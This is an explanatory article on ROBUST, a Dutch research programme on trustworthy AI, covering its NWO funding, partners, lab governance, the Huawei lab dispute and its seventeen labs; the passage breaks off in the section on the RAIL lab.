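# ROBUST: the Dutch research programme on trustworthy AI-based systems for sustainable growth

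## How ROBUST was funded and who takes part

ROBUST is a ten-year Dutch research programme on trustworthy artificial intelligence, meaning AI systems that people can safely rely on. Its full title is *Trustworthy AI-based Systems for Sustainable Growth*. Universities, medical centres, companies and public bodies carry it out together, led by the University of Amsterdam. They plan to set up 17 research labs, in fields such as health care, energy, logistics and media, and to train 170 PhD candidates. The total budget is €87.3 million. The largest contribution the organisers have named is €25 million from the Dutch Research Council (NWO), the main public funder of research in the Netherlands.

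ROBUST grew out of the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a network of joint labs that began in April 2018 at the Amsterdam Science Park. In each lab, a university or other research organisation works with an outside partner, usually a company. A standard ICAI lab has at least five PhD students who work with that partner for five years. ICAI had 30 labs in September 2021, when the University of Amsterdam announced the plan to add 17 more. The figure of 170 PhD candidates comes from two sets of five students for each of the 17 labs. ICAI has since grown beyond ROBUST and introduced its 58th lab in February 2026.

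### The Long-Term Programme scheme

NWO's €25 million comes from its Long-Term Programme (LTP) scheme, which funds consortia of public and private organisations for ten years. The scheme aims to build up a whole scientific field in the Netherlands, whereas an ordinary grant would pay for a single project. The terms that applied to ROBUST are in NWO's call for proposals, *Lange Termijn Programma’s Strategiegedreven consortia met impact, Call for proposals 2020* (2020).

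NWO matches the companies' cash contributions, and normally each side covers 30% of the total budget. The NWO grant must be between €9 million and €25 million. Knowledge institutes (universities, university medical centres and other research organisations) must contribute at least another 10%, in cash or in kind. The consortium can choose how to fund the remaining 30%. If a programme costs more than €83.3 million, the €25 million limit reduces NWO's share to below 30%, as it does for ROBUST, whose budget is just above that threshold.

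Applicants went through three stages. They first registered an initiative by January 2021 so that other groups could see it and join. By April they submitted a pre-proposal, the only stage at which consortia competed. For each winner, NWO reserved ten times the cash that companies had already promised, up to a ceiling of €25 million, so €2.5 million in promises was enough to reserve the full amount. The winners then had twelve months to write a full proposal, with one possible extension of three months.

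NWO judged each full proposal on its own merits. Five referees from abroad reviewed the proposal, and the applicants replied. A committee then interviewed the applicants and scored the proposal on four equally weighted criteria: impact, long-term perspective, research quality and the make-up of the consortium. A proposal had to be rated "very good" or better to receive the funding reserved for it.

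NWO had €40 million for the whole funding round and reserved €25 million of it for ROBUST. It selected two consortia, according to the Netherlands AI Coalition, which is a ROBUST partner.

### One grant, announced twice

Because of the two-step procedure, the University of Amsterdam announced the same €25 million from NWO twice, first in September 2021 and again in January 2023. The second announcement called the money "additional" (University of Amsterdam, 2023), which could lead readers to think that ROBUST received €50 million.

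The funding announced for ROBUST in 2021 was a reservation, and the 2023 grant was the award of that same money. The Netherlands AI Coalition explained in 2021 that referees and an assessment committee still had to review the final proposal. TU Delft's *ROBUST multi year research into more reliable artificial intelligence* described the programme as "pre-selected", with NWO's assessment of the full plan a year away. No programme in this round could receive more than €25 million over its ten years, so the 2023 grant cannot have come on top of the amount reserved in 2021. It was additional only to what the other funders were paying.

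Some partners announced ROBUST's funding in 2021 before NWO had guaranteed it. In Radboudumc's *Large AI project receives over €95 million for ten years* (2021), Bram van Ginneken, a professor of AI at the medical centre and one of the applicants, spoke of "guaranteed funding for the next ten years". Maastricht University's *ROBUST and reliable* more cautiously called ROBUST a consortium "applying for an NWO grant".

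The programme changed somewhat between the two announcements. Holland High Tech's *NWO funds ten years of AI research with 25 million euros* (2023) and ICAI's *LTP Robust* both give the later partner counts.

| | September 2021 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | over €95 million | €87.3 million |
| NWO grant | €25 million (reserved) | €25 million (awarded) |
| Knowledge institutes | 21 | 17 |
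| Companies | 23 | 19 |
| Societal organisations | 10 | 15 |
| All partners | 54 | 51 |
| Planned labs | 17 | 17 |

The budget fell by roughly €8 million, and the University of Amsterdam gave no reason when it announced the new total. The loss of four companies is an obvious possible reason, but this is a guess, because nobody has published what those companies had promised. The number of labs stayed the same. NWO's contribution did too, so its share of the total rose from about 26% to about 29%.

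The OECD's *ROBUST* (2025), an entry in its online catalogue of AI policies, gives a third date, with 2022 as the start year. The full proposal was due that year, and it may also be a formal starting date, but the award became public only in January 2023. The entry is a weak guide in any case, since it went online in October 2025 and still lists the 54 partners of 2021.

### Where the €87.3 million comes from

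Published figures cover two parts of the budget. NWO pays €25 million (28.6%), and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate pays €7.5 million (8.6%). The remaining €54.8 million, almost 63%, comes from companies, knowledge institutes and any other contributors.

The split of that €54.8 million between cash and in-kind contributions is not public, but NWO's rules set some minimums. Companies had to contribute at least 30% of the total in cash, which for ROBUST means about €26.2 million. Knowledge institutes had to contribute at least 10%, or €8.7 million, in cash or in kind. The rules don't specify the source or form of the remaining €19.9 million or so, which could be more company cash, staff time or university money.

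In 2021, TU Delft wrote that industry provides a third of the financial contribution, while Radboudumc wrote that the participating companies "largely" fund the programme. A third is consistent with the funding minimums, but "largely" is a stretch. Even if companies supplied everything except the NWO grant, the ministry's money and the universities' minimum, their share of the 2023 budget would be about 53%, and part of that could be in kind.

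In-kind contributions add to the total budget but don't give labs money to spend. Under the LTP rules, a company may count its own staff's time at up to €119 an hour. At the standard 1,400 working hours a year, one full-time employee can add up to €166,600 a year to the budget. NWO excludes some in-kind contributions, including discounts on commercial prices and the hours of academics with permanent posts.

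Co-funding does not pass through NWO. According to ICAI's *Budget & Accounting*, a page of guidance for its labs, the NWO and ministry subsidies are separate streams that must be tracked and reported separately, and each lab is responsible for its own finances. The University of Amsterdam, as lead applicant, has to report to NWO every year on what the co-funders have paid, and an accountant's statement is due after five years. The €87.3 million is therefore best read as a sum of commitments, and the accountant's statement should show how much of it has been paid.

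The total works out to about €514,000 for each of the 170 PhD positions, but it also covers other costs. Radboudumc reported in 2021 that each lab would also get a permanent member of staff and support from scientific programmers. NWO lets applicants budget for postdoctoral researchers and for up to €15,000 a year in materials and travel per full-time research post. They can also budget up to 5% of the grant for programme management and up to 5% for knowledge transfer. TU Delft said in 2023 that it had also received funds for "AI clinics", which help small and medium-sized firms. Part of the money need not go to universities. Half of the company cash that NWO matches must pay for research at knowledge institutes or universities of applied sciences, while the other half may pay for research elsewhere.

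The funding averages about €5.1 million per lab over ten years, or roughly half a million euros a year, including contributions in kind.

### The applicants, the partners and AiNed

The programme leader is Maarten de Rijke, university professor of artificial intelligence and information retrieval at the University of Amsterdam and scientific director of ICAI. The University of Amsterdam named six co-applicants in 2021:

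- Mark van den Brand, Eindhoven University of Technology
- Arie van Deursen, Delft University of Technology
- Bram van Ginneken, Radboudumc
- Eva van Rikxoort, Thirona
- Clarisa Sánchez Gutiérrez, University of Amsterdam
- Nava Tintarev, Maastricht University

Van Rikxoort is the only one from a company. NWO wanted at least one business representative to help lead the programme, and Van Rikxoort presumably fills that role. Van Rikxoort's company, Thirona, has close academic ties, however. Radboudumc describes it as a spin-off of the medical centre and the firm Delft Imaging. Tintarev was also chair for the integration of the humanities and social sciences. That role addresses another condition of the scheme, that a programme has to combine the natural, technical or health sciences with at least one of those two areas.

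The leadership of ROBUST and ICAI overlaps considerably. De Rijke leads both, and Van Deursen was on ICAI's advisory board when he applied. However, NWO asks every long-term programme to set up an advisory body, preferably made up of outsiders, and sends a member of its own staff as an observer.

Of the 51 partners, 19 are companies that co-fund the programme. Another 15 are neither companies nor knowledge institutes. ICAI calls them "collaborating partners", which leaves unclear whether they contribute money, so the growth of this group from 10 to 15 may not have added any funding.

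ROBUST's relation to AiNed, a separate public investment programme for AI, has changed over time. AiNed is paid for by the National Growth Fund, a government fund for long-term investment. In 2021 the University of Amsterdam listed AiNed as a supporter of ROBUST alongside NWO, and Maastricht University expected ROBUST to receive AiNed money. By January 2023 the two programmes were described as "complementary" and were to cooperate on spreading and applying results and on keeping talent in the country. The University of Amsterdam did not say whether the ministry's €7.5 million was connected to AiNed.

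The government treats AiNed and ROBUST as two programmes. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), a written exchange with the lower house of parliament, the economics minister described AiNed and the ten-year programme ROBUST separately. A government letter to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, also lists them separately among AI investments totalling around €325 million.

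### The second five years

The University of Amsterdam announced in January 2023 that ROBUST would recruit 85 PhD candidates in the coming year and another 85 in five years' time, so around 2028. The plans for the second group are less settled, because when NWO approves a long-term programme, it awards the budget for the first five years only. The application contains a detailed plan for that period, but only a sketch, a general spending plan and letters of intent from companies for the second period.

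To get the rest, the consortium has to go through a mid-term evaluation and then submit a detailed work plan and budget before the first period ends. NWO uses these to decide on its contribution to the second period. The figures of €25 million and 170 PhD candidates cover the whole plan, but in 2023 NWO had firmly committed to only the first cohort of 85. The split of the €25 million between the two periods is not public.

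If the period is counted from 2022 or early 2023, the decision on a second phase is due around 2027. Preparations had begun by the autumn of 2025, when ICAI listed "ROBUST second phase" among several items in a 25-minute block of general updates at an online community meeting on 9 October. Neither ICAI nor NWO appears to have published a decision since.

An article from the programme's leadership might suggest that this money is in danger. In September 2024, De Rijke and Esther Smit, then ICAI's business director, wrote *Einde aan een Nederlandse traditie in onderzoek en innovatie?* ("End of a Dutch tradition in research and innovation?") to protest against the abolition of the *PPS-toeslag*. This allowance from the economics ministry added about 30% of public money to research projects in which companies had invested heavily. They argued that the government now steered research money towards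 its own agenda, and that partnerships which depend on large company contributions were declining quickly as a result.

The allowance is a different instrument from the LTP scheme, and the article does not mention ROBUST. The LTP scheme also continued, and NWO (2024) kept the range of €9 million to €25 million and the limit of 30% when it opened a later round. It is unclear which scheme provided the ministry's €7.5 million, because the University of Amsterdam did not name it.

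ROBUST's funding is still indirectly at risk, because NWO's contribution depends on company cash and the programme started with letters of intent for the second period. If De Rijke and Smit are right that companies are pulling back from this kind of research, ROBUST could have trouble turning those letters into money, even with NWO willing to pay its share.

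## What ROBUST means by trustworthy AI and how its labs are run

According to ICAI's *LTP Robust Program Dimensions* (2024), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. ROBUST's funders are paying for research on only the last of these.

ICAI doesn't cite a source for this division, but it matches the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an independent expert group published in 2019. Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the European Commission had set up the group in June 2018. According to AI Standards Hub's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, a lawful system complies with the law and an ethical one respects ethical principles and values. A system must also be robust, meaning technically and socially sound, because AI can do harm even when the people behind it mean well.

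The expert group considered each component necessary but not sufficient on its own. By that standard, a system built on ROBUST's research could still be untrustworthy even if the programme succeeded completely. For example, a face recognition system might be accurate and hard to fool, but the police force using it might have no legal right to do so.

ICAI's *LTP Robust Program Dimensions* (2025), an updated version of the same page, adds that ROBUST focuses on "the technical aspects of trustworthiness". But ROBUST's technical agenda includes equal treatment of different groups and the protection of privacy, which are also legal and ethical matters.

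### Two routes to trust

ICAI describes two ways to establish trust in an AI system. One is explainability, which means revealing the system's inner workings. The other is to show that the system meets verifiable guarantees "in a principled or empirical manner", which presumably means by mathematical argument or by testing. The guarantees cover accuracy, reliability, repeatability, resilience and safety.

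Descriptions of ROBUST list either five or six dimensions of trustworthy AI, depending on whether they count explainability as one. The 2021 announcement, which Amsterdam Science Park reprinted, lists five "hallmarks", and the OECD also counts five. ICAI's programme page adds explainability as a sixth. The agenda doesn't seem to have changed, since the Netherlands AI Coalition already called explanations an essential part of the research in 2021. Some English texts also have "security" where ICAI has "safety", probably because the Dutch word *veiligheid* can mean either.

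Nava Tintarev, the ROBUST co-applicant who studies explanations, gave Maastricht University the example of Amazon's hiring algorithm, which was trained on data from mostly male successful candidates and failed to identify women as viable candidates. A recruiter who could see the basis for a recommendation might notice this. Tintarev wants people to be able to trust or distrust a system "for the right reasons", so an explanation succeeds if it makes a user trust a bad system less.

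The early plans were more specific about the other route. The Netherlands AI Coalition wrote that ROBUST would formalise reliability in "charters", explicit guarantees about how a system is intended to behave. Tintarev and the OECD called them contracts. ICAI's later pages use neither term and refer only to "verifiable guarantees". None of these descriptions includes an example of a guarantee.

ICAI defines the five dimensions briefly, mostly by naming something that each one includes:

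- Accuracy includes "well-defined and explained contexts of usage". A score therefore has to come with a statement of where it applies.
- Reliability includes parity with respect to sensitive attributes, such as sex or ethnicity. Engineers normally use the word for a system that keeps working consistently, so this reading brings fairness into a technical term.
- Repeatability means that results can be repeated and reproduced. It includes audit trails, which are records that let someone else check how a result came about.
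- Resilience covers adversarial examples and distribution shift. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use.
- Safety includes privacy-preserving machine learning, which aims to train and use models without exposing personal data.

ICAI sets no thresholds for any of these and does not specify which kind of parity it means. A medical model could detect disease equally well in two groups and still raise more false alarms in one of them.

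### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a hospital tests a model that looks for tumours in scans. The model finds 90 of 100 tumours in patient group A and 78 of 100 in group B. Its developers have guaranteed that it will find at least 80% of tumours overall and that its detection rates for the two groups will differ by no more than 5 percentage points.

Overall, the model finds 168 of 200 tumours, or 84%, so it passes on accuracy, although a full test of accuracy would also count false alarms. It misses 22 tumours in group B but only 10 in group A, so the detection rates differ by 12 percentage points and the model fails on parity.

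The overall score can hide this problem even more when group B is small. If nine out of ten tumours were in group A, the same model would find about 89% of all tumours, a higher overall score with no improvement for either group.

Parity alone isn't enough either. If the developers made the model worse for group A, so that it found 78 of 100 tumours in both groups, the gap would disappear, but the model would now fail on accuracy.

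Sample size matters too. With 100 tumours in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 22 points, so the true gap could still be within the guarantee. With 1,000 tumours in each group and the same detection rates, the interval would be about 9 to 15 points, and the failure would be clear.

To test resilience, the developers could run the same model, without retraining it, at a second hospital with different scanners and patients. Suppose it finds 81 of 100 tumours in group A there and 60 of 100 in group B. The overall detection rate drops to 70.5% and the gap between the groups grows to 21 points, so the model fails both guarantees. More testing at the first hospital would not have revealed this. The developers could improve the model or limit their guarantees to the first hospital, which would be an example of ICAI's "contexts of usage".

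### What the agenda covers

Several of these topics are also standard problems in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. ICAI's agenda lists adversarial examples, distribution shift, privacy, parity between groups, explainability and verifiable guarantees.

ROBUST's description of safety does not mention loss of control over highly capable systems, models that deceive their developers, or the deliberate misuse of AI for purposes such as cyberattacks. The word "safety" therefore has a narrower meaning in ROBUST than in debates about those risks.

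This choice of scope fits the programme. ICAI says that ROBUST studies trustworthiness in health care, infrastructure, energy and the service industry, where problems such as a model working badly at a second hospital are pressing. Some of the research could also be useful for more capable systems, since they too have to cope with unfamiliar situations, but ROBUST doesn't present this as an aim.

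Tintarev said that ROBUST would actively involve social scientists and humanities scholars, and gave news recommendation as an example. Before building a fair recommender, its designers have to decide whether all voices should be heard equally or the majority opinion should be the most prominent, a choice that accuracy tests cannot settle.

### The Sustainable Development Goals

The "sustainable growth" in ROBUST's title refers partly to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals for 2030 on subjects such as poverty, health and climate. De Rijke said in the University of Amsterdam's *Total project budget of over 87 million, including 17 new labs* (2023) that ROBUST was unique because its labs contribute to these goals as well as having economic and technological objectives.

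The link to the goals is fairly loose in practice. ICAI says the algorithms will address objectives "motivated by" the goals and that it has aligned its research agenda with them. The goals affect which problems the labs choose but don't commit them to any particular result.

There is no sign that anyone measures the labs' contribution to the SDGs. ICAI's *Reporting, Monitoring & Evaluation*, a page of guidance for the labs, lists publications, software releases and patents as performance indicators, but has no indicators for the SDGs or the six dimensions. A lab could therefore do well on every listed indicator without helping patients or saving energy, though the annual reports to NWO may describe social impact.

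### How a lab works

ICAI's guide for its labs also applies to those in ROBUST, according to ICAI's *Introduction*. A lab starts from a research agenda that the university and its partners draw up together. ICAI's *Lab Principles* calls for shared ownership and gives 25 researchers as the most a lab can manage. A lab runs for five years because its PhD students have four-year contracts and can't all start on the same day.

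ICAI's *Structure & Organization* sets out who does what, although labs may adjust the model. The governing board has one representative from each partner and must meet twice a year. It approves the project plan and the budget, reviews progress and discusses whether to extend the lab. It also appoints at least two scientific directors, so that the lab doesn't depend on one person. The directors hire the PhD students and are responsible for the quality of the research.

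The lab manager, usually an assistant professor, handles day-to-day supervision and sees each student every week. An industry lead at the partner is the main contact for the directors, and every student has both an academic and an industry supervisor. Students start with a case that matters to the partner, work on it for perhaps six to nine months, and finish it with a publication before moving on to the next case.

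Students can spend about one day a week at the partner's premises. With five students, that amounts to one full-time researcher on site. ICAI insists that they are not working for the company and should not do engineering or other extra tasks for it. The visits are meant to give students access to data and to people who know the problem, and to let them share their findings with the partner.

ROBUST labs must also report every quarter. The lab manager gathers data on the students' progress, and the directors approve the report. A member of ROBUST's programme committee then discusses it with the lab before it becomes final. These reports form the basis of the annual programme report to NWO.

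The reporting year runs from 1 September to 31 August. This fits Eindhoven University of Technology's record of the project, which dates it from 1 September 2022 to 31 August 2027. These dates probably mark the first five-year period.

### Can paying partners steer or delay the research?

An obvious objection to this model is that companies which pay for research may influence what it studies and when the results come out.

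Partners are meant to steer the research, and they do. They help write the agenda, vote on the plan and the budget, and may have a seat on the scientific board. They also have a say in appointing and dismissing the scientific directors, who are supposed to guard the quality of the work. NWO also wants partners to be active. Its *KIC Langetermijnprogramma's 2024* (2024), the call for a later round of the scheme, requires every consortium member to help formulate the research questions.

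De Rijke and Smit defended this approach in their 2024 article on research funding, arguing that all sides in the Netherlands share ownership of research, so it is not left to an all-powerful government or to the "ambitions and whims of market parties". That is a reasonable answer to the charge that companies dictate the agenda. It is less convincing for questions that no partner wants to ask, because a company has little reason to pay for a study that might conclude that its product should be withdrawn.

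A partner could also put pressure on a lab by threatening to stop paying. Under NWO's 2024 call, co-funders may not make their contribution depend on the research reaching a certain stage, which rules out one form of this pressure. However, ROBUST received its grant under the 2020 call, so this rule may not apply to it.

ICAI's *Publishing Results & Software* states that "all results will be published" and that all software will be open source, but publication can be delayed if the intellectual property terms in a lab's agreement with its partner require it. The directors must consult the partner before publishing and tell PhD students about any restrictions before the students start.

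ICAI's rules therefore allow a partner to delay a paper but not to suppress it. ICAI sets no maximum delay. A month would hardly matter to a student on a four-year contract, but a year could leave a thesis chapter unpublished when the contract ends.

A company could also gain power over a student through data. To prevent this, ICAI's *Use of Data in the Research* tells labs to make sure students can always publish on open data. ICAI says companies rarely make their own data open, so it advises labs to use data that is already available. Students can still run experiments on the company's data, preferably on the company's systems.

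This protects the student, but it has a drawback. De Rijke describes the labs' approach as "twin-win": they publish openly and also test their findings in practice. If the practical test uses private data, outsiders can check only the published research. The practical test is the more informative about whether the system works in real use, but it is weaker evidence by ROBUST's own standard of repeatability.

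These written rules don't show how the labs behave. Each lab has its own agreement, which may be stricter or looser than the guide suggests. ICAI's indicators wouldn't reveal much about delays either, because they count publications, not the time papers spend waiting for a partner. A better test would be to compare when labs finished papers with when they released them, and to ask former PhD students what they had to leave out.

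### The Huawei dispute

No published criticism of industry funding appears to name ICAI or ROBUST. The closest case is a dispute that began in 2020 over the DReaMS Lab, a search technology lab that the Chinese company Huawei funded at the University of Amsterdam and VU Amsterdam. De Rijke was one of the lab's directors, as VU Amsterdam's *Dreams lab* shows, and the lab's publication rules resembled ICAI's.

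Huawei paid €3.5 million over four years for up to nine researchers. In Times Higher Education's *Amsterdam's AI lab seen as test case for Huawei collaboration* (2020), co-director Frank van Harmelen listed three safeguards: the researchers were free to publish all results, the universities employed all the staff, and the data stayed on university servers that Huawei could not access.

Van Harmelen gave more detail in *'A derailing social discussion is a risk factor'*, an interview with Ad Valvas, VU Amsterdam's independent news outlet. He said researchers had to show each article to Huawei, which then had one month to apply for a patent before publication. He also said that an early description of work on filtering offensive text included "cultural conflicts" as a category to detect, which the researchers found too political and had removed. If this account is right, the researchers could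 resist an unwanted change to their agenda, but they did so in private negotiations that the public would not have known about without the interview.

A group of academics attacked the deal in an open statement, which Donestech's *Funding Matters* reproduces. They accepted that the researchers could publish freely and choose their own staff, but objected to Huawei's right to apply for patents. They objected mainly to the choice of partner. They accused Huawei of taking part in the persecution of Uighurs in China, and argued that the universities were lending it legitimacy without weighing the ethics of the deal. They also wrote that the University of Amsterdam's general ethics committee had reportedly not met for two years and had no chair.

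The University of Amsterdam (2021) defended the lab in response to a newspaper opinion piece. It said the contract guaranteed open publication, the universities had consulted the national authorities, and nobody could use search technology for European languages for ethnic profiling. It condemned the reported profiling by Huawei and promised more clarity about how it decides on such partnerships. In Ad Valvas' *'Should one always refuse to partner up with controversial companies?'*, Van Harmelen argued that working with Huawei's European branch could encourage positive change within the company.

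The dispute does little to support the fear that companies suppress results, since even the critics agreed that the researchers were free to publish. For ROBUST, it raises the harder question of who decides whether a partner is acceptable. ICAI's *Ethics & Compliance* leaves this to the universities. Labs must follow their host institution's procedures and are advised to take questions about ethics or harmful uses of their technology to its committees. If the critics were right about the Amsterdam committee, this would have offered little protection at the time.

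The rules for the funding scheme have since become stricter. Under NWO's 2024 call, applicants must follow the national guideline on knowledge security, which covers the transfer of sensitive technology, covert foreign influence and cooperation with countries that do not respect fundamental rights. But the guideline mainly concerns foreign states, so the university's own committee would still have to judge the ethics of working with a Dutch company.

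## The seventeen labs and the problems they took on

The 17 ROBUST labs work on problems ranging from lung cancer to parking trains. They are easy to confuse with the other labs in ICAI's network. ICAI numbers its labs roughly in the order they began, and only 12 of the 17 labs numbered 35 to 51 belong to ROBUST. The other five ROBUST labs (RAIL, GENIUS, REM, STROKE and EAISI Mobility) have lower numbers.

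Announcements from the host institutions confirm all 17 labs. AI4MRI appears in Leiden University's *Artificial intelligence project to accelerate MRI scans receives 2 million euros* (2023), and ASMPT in Radboud University's *ROBUST AI programme receives additional €25 million in funding*. FEP and EAISI Mobility appear in Eindhoven University of Technology's *ROBUST AI program receives additional €25 million in funding*. The Nijmegen notice *Four new AI labs start with a total of 16 million euros* covers MERAI, Healthy AI, AI for Parkinson and CARA.

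Erasmus University Rotterdam announced STROKE and TAIMRI, while TU Delft announced RAIL and AI for Energy Grids. The Jheronimus Academy of Data Science (JADS) announced SAFEGUARD, ILUSTRE and REM. Maastricht University's *Darian Meacham appointed co-investigator in national ROBUST programme* names TAIM and GENIUS as ROBUST labs.

The last column of the table gives the dimension of trustworthiness most prominent in descriptions of each lab. "Inferred" marks a judgement based on the research problem, and a dash means there is too little information to judge.

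| Lab | Host institutes | Outside partners | Problem | Main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERAI | Radboudumc | MeVis Medical Solutions | Lung cancer on CT scans | Resilience |
| Healthy AI | Radboudumc, UMC Groningen, Twente | Siemens Healthineers | Prostate cancer on MRI scans | Repeatability |
| AI for Parkinson | Radboudumc, Radboud University | Verily | Monitoring symptoms at home | Explainability |
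| CARA | Radboudumc, Amsterdam UMC, University of Amsterdam | Abbott | Dangerous plaques in coronary arteries | Reliability |
| STROKE | Erasmus MC, Erasmus University | Philips | Decisions from emergency call to rehabilitation | Safety (inferred) |
| TAIMRI | Erasmus MC, Erasmus University | GE HealthCare | MRI diagnosis of brain, bone and soft tissue | Accuracy |
| AI4MRI | Leiden University Medical Center, Leiden University | Philips | Faster MRI scans | Resilience (inferred) |
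| AI for Energy Grids | TU Delft, Twente, Radboud University, HAN | Alliander | Energy storage capacity | – |
| RAIL | TU Delft, Utrecht | NS, ProRail | Planning trains at railway hubs | Resilience |
| EAISI Mobility | TU/e | NXP | AI for mobility, including its ethics | – |
| GENIUS | TU Delft, Maastricht | dsm-firmenich, Kickstart AI | Managing knowledge in large organisations | Reliability and accuracy |
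| FEP | TU/e | GN Hearing | Hearing technology (inferred from the partner) | – |
| ASMPT | Radboud University | ASMPT | Controlling chip production | Resilience (inferred) |
| REM | University of Amsterdam, JADS | DPG Media | Transparent AI for media companies | Explainability |
| TAIM | University of Amsterdam, Maastricht | RTL | Diversity and inclusion in media | Reliability (inferred) |
| SAFEGUARD | JADS | Deloitte | Not given in the announcement | – |
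| ILUSTRE | JADS | LaNubia | Sustainability in Curaçao | – |

The labs don't always use these words in ICAI's sense. ICAI includes equal treatment of different groups under reliability, but CARA and GENIUS seem to use the term to mean only that users can depend on the results. TAIM's use is closest to ICAI's.

### Why so many labs are in health care

Seven of the 17 labs work in health care, three in energy and transport (AI for Energy Grids, RAIL and EAISI Mobility), three in industry (GENIUS, FEP and ASMPT) and two in media (REM and TAIM). Of the remaining two, SAFEGUARD, with the accountancy and consulting firm Deloitte, is the closest to finance, and ILUSTRE is the closest to a public-interest lab.

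The funding model probably explains much of this. Van Ginneken said in Radboudumc's 2021 announcement that industry money on this scale is hard to find in many fields. Medical AI is an exception, because companies that want to sell it need patient data and advice from doctors, which hospitals have. ROBUST requires company cash, so it attracts labs in fields where companies expect the research to lead to a product. In ICAI's CARA Lab, for example, Abbott's role includes building the finished algorithms into its commercial imaging systems.

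Five of the seven health labs mainly produce or analyse medical images, and three of those focus on MRI. Each of the three partners with a different scanner manufacturer (Siemens Healthineers, GE HealthCare or Philips). Testing one lab's model on scans from another lab's machines would be a good check on resilience, but the announcements mention no such plan and the companies are competitors.

Some of the health labs want AI to make decisions as well as help with them. ICAI's *MERAI Lab* describes a future system that would sort lung screening scans by itself, so that experts read only the abnormal ones and some for which the AI's result is uncertain. If the AI wrongly clears an unfamiliar type of scan, no doctor will look at it. The lab therefore also works on detecting inputs that differ from the training data, known as out-of-distribution detection.

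Six of the seven health labs use one of their five PhD projects to study ethics, trust or the effects of AI on hospital work. The project in ICAI's *AI for Parkinson Lab* is about what would justify the trust of patients, carers and doctors in remote monitoring, while the one in its *TAIMRI Lab* is about what influences whether people accept AI in radiology. Research on acceptance could help to introduce a bad tool as well as a good one.

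ROBUST gives less attention to problems that no company is funding. None of its labs has a ministry, city or regulator as its main partner, although its partners NS, ProRail and Alliander run important public infrastructure. ICAI does work with public bodies outside ROBUST. The University of Amsterdam lists ICAI labs with the City of Amsterdam, the police and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Food, which the 2023 announcements mention as one of ROBUST's fields, has no lab of its own, though several GENIUS projects deal with food systems.

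### What changed after the 2021 plan

The 2021 plan had eight health labs, five of them led by Radboudumc. One of the five would have expanded the existing Thira Lab with Thirona to develop AI for lung diseases and for pregnancy ultrasounds in developing countries. Thira is missing from the 2023 announcements, for no publicly stated reason, and Radboudumc now leads four labs. The loss is notable because Thirona had supplied the only co-applicant from a company. The total stayed at 17, so a lab outside health care presumably took Thira's place.

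Verily, a life sciences company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was originally going to join AI for Health, an existing lab in Nijmegen. It instead became the partner of a separate lab, AI for Parkinson.

GENIUS is very probably the lab that TU Delft announced in January 2023 as TROIKA. TROIKA was about reliably developing "collaborative knowledge structures" for more accurate decisions. ICAI now describes GENIUS as contributing to reliability and accuracy in "collaborative knowledge engineering", almost the same subject. TROIKA does not appear in ICAI's list, and GENIUS fills the only place left among the 17. However, neither TU Delft nor ICAI mentions a name change in its announcement.

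If TROIKA and GENIUS are the same lab, its emphasis changed along with its name. TU Delft's description of TROIKA did not mention generative AI, whereas ICAI (2024) made it central to GENIUS. One of the five projects in ICAI's *GENIUS Lab* tries to make generative models more reliable by combining them with structured knowledge, such as a database of facts and the links between them. Another studies the ethics of working with such models.

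TU/e created EAISI Mobility by extending an existing ICAI lab with the chip company NXP and adding research on ethics. This may explain why the 2023 announcements gave ICAI's new total as 46 labs rather than 47 (30 existing labs plus 17 new ones).

The labs also started at different times. ICAI dates RAIL to 2022, but the University of Amsterdam (2023) was still recruiting a PhD student for TAIM in April 2023. GENIUS launched at the start of 2024. *ICAIlab Trustworthy AI for MRI*, a page by the Rotterdam imaging group BIGR, gives the same start for TAIMRI. A four-year PhD that began in January 2024 would finish around the end of 2027, some months after ROBUST's first period appears to end in August. The mid-term evaluation will therefore probably have to judge some labs before their students have finished.

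ICAI's list does not mark any of the 17 labs as completed.

### AI4MRI: faster scans and their effect on hospitals

An MRI examination usually takes between 15 minutes and an hour, and the patient has to lie still in a narrow, noisy space. AI4MRI aims to shorten a full examination to under five minutes.

The scanner saves time by collecting less data, and AI then reconstructs the image. The AI may fill a gap with something that looks convincing but isn't there, or remove a real abnormality, even when the image is sharp.

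One of the five PhD projects in ICAI's *AI4MRI Lab* deals with these "hallucinations" and with blurring caused by patients moving. Another uses the overlap between the different kinds of image that an examination often includes of the same body part. With this overlap, the scanner may not need to collect a full set of data for each image.

Another project covers the heart, which is hard to scan because it never stops moving. The researchers want to make moving three-dimensional images while patients breathe freely. A separate project deals with new scanning techniques, which have little training data.

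In the fifth project, Bram Klievink's research group at Leiden's Faculty of Governance and Global Affairs studies how a hospital adopts the technology and how this affects employees, patients and the organisation, as Leiden University's *AI4MRI Lab* explains. This matters because faster scanning doesn't automatically shorten waiting lists. Staff still have to prepare each patient, and a radiologist still has to read the images.

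Much of the groundwork predates ROBUST. The medical centre and Philips formed their partnership in 2019 and won an international competition for fast MRI reconstruction. By September 2021 they had begun including patients in a study (Leiden University, 2021). By the 2023 announcement, Philips had brought the first results to market as SmartSpeed.

Leiden University puts AI4MRI's share of the funding at €2.1 million. It also says, wrongly, that NWO granted ROBUST the full €87 million, so it is unclear which funders' money the €2.1 million includes. An equal split of the NWO and ministry subsidies would give each lab about €1.9 million.

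### RAIL: planning trains at busy hubs

Demand for rail transport in the Netherlands is growing, but new track is expensive and there is often no room for it. RAIL tries to make better use of the existing track around large stations. It works with NS, the main passenger railway, and ProRail, which manages the network.

The lab focuses on what happens to trains between journeys. Planners must decide which train will run which service, where it will park, how it will get there and when staff will clean and inspect it. Planning a complex hub takes NS and ProRail two days, according to ICAI's *Less Delays Through the Smart Use of AI* (2026).

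To see why delays are such a problem, suppose two trains have to spend the night on the same dead-end track. Train A should arrive first and leave last, so that train B can park in front of it. If A is late and arrives after B, it will block B's way out in the morning, and someone will have to move it. Keeping a second track free would prevent this, but the yard would then have room for fewer trains. RAIL has to find plans that tolerate delays without giving up much capacity. TU Delft's *ICAI RAIL lab* describes this trade-off as one of the lab's biggest challenges.

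The PhD projects in ICAI's *RAIL Lab* approach this from several sides:

- how human planners and planning software can work together
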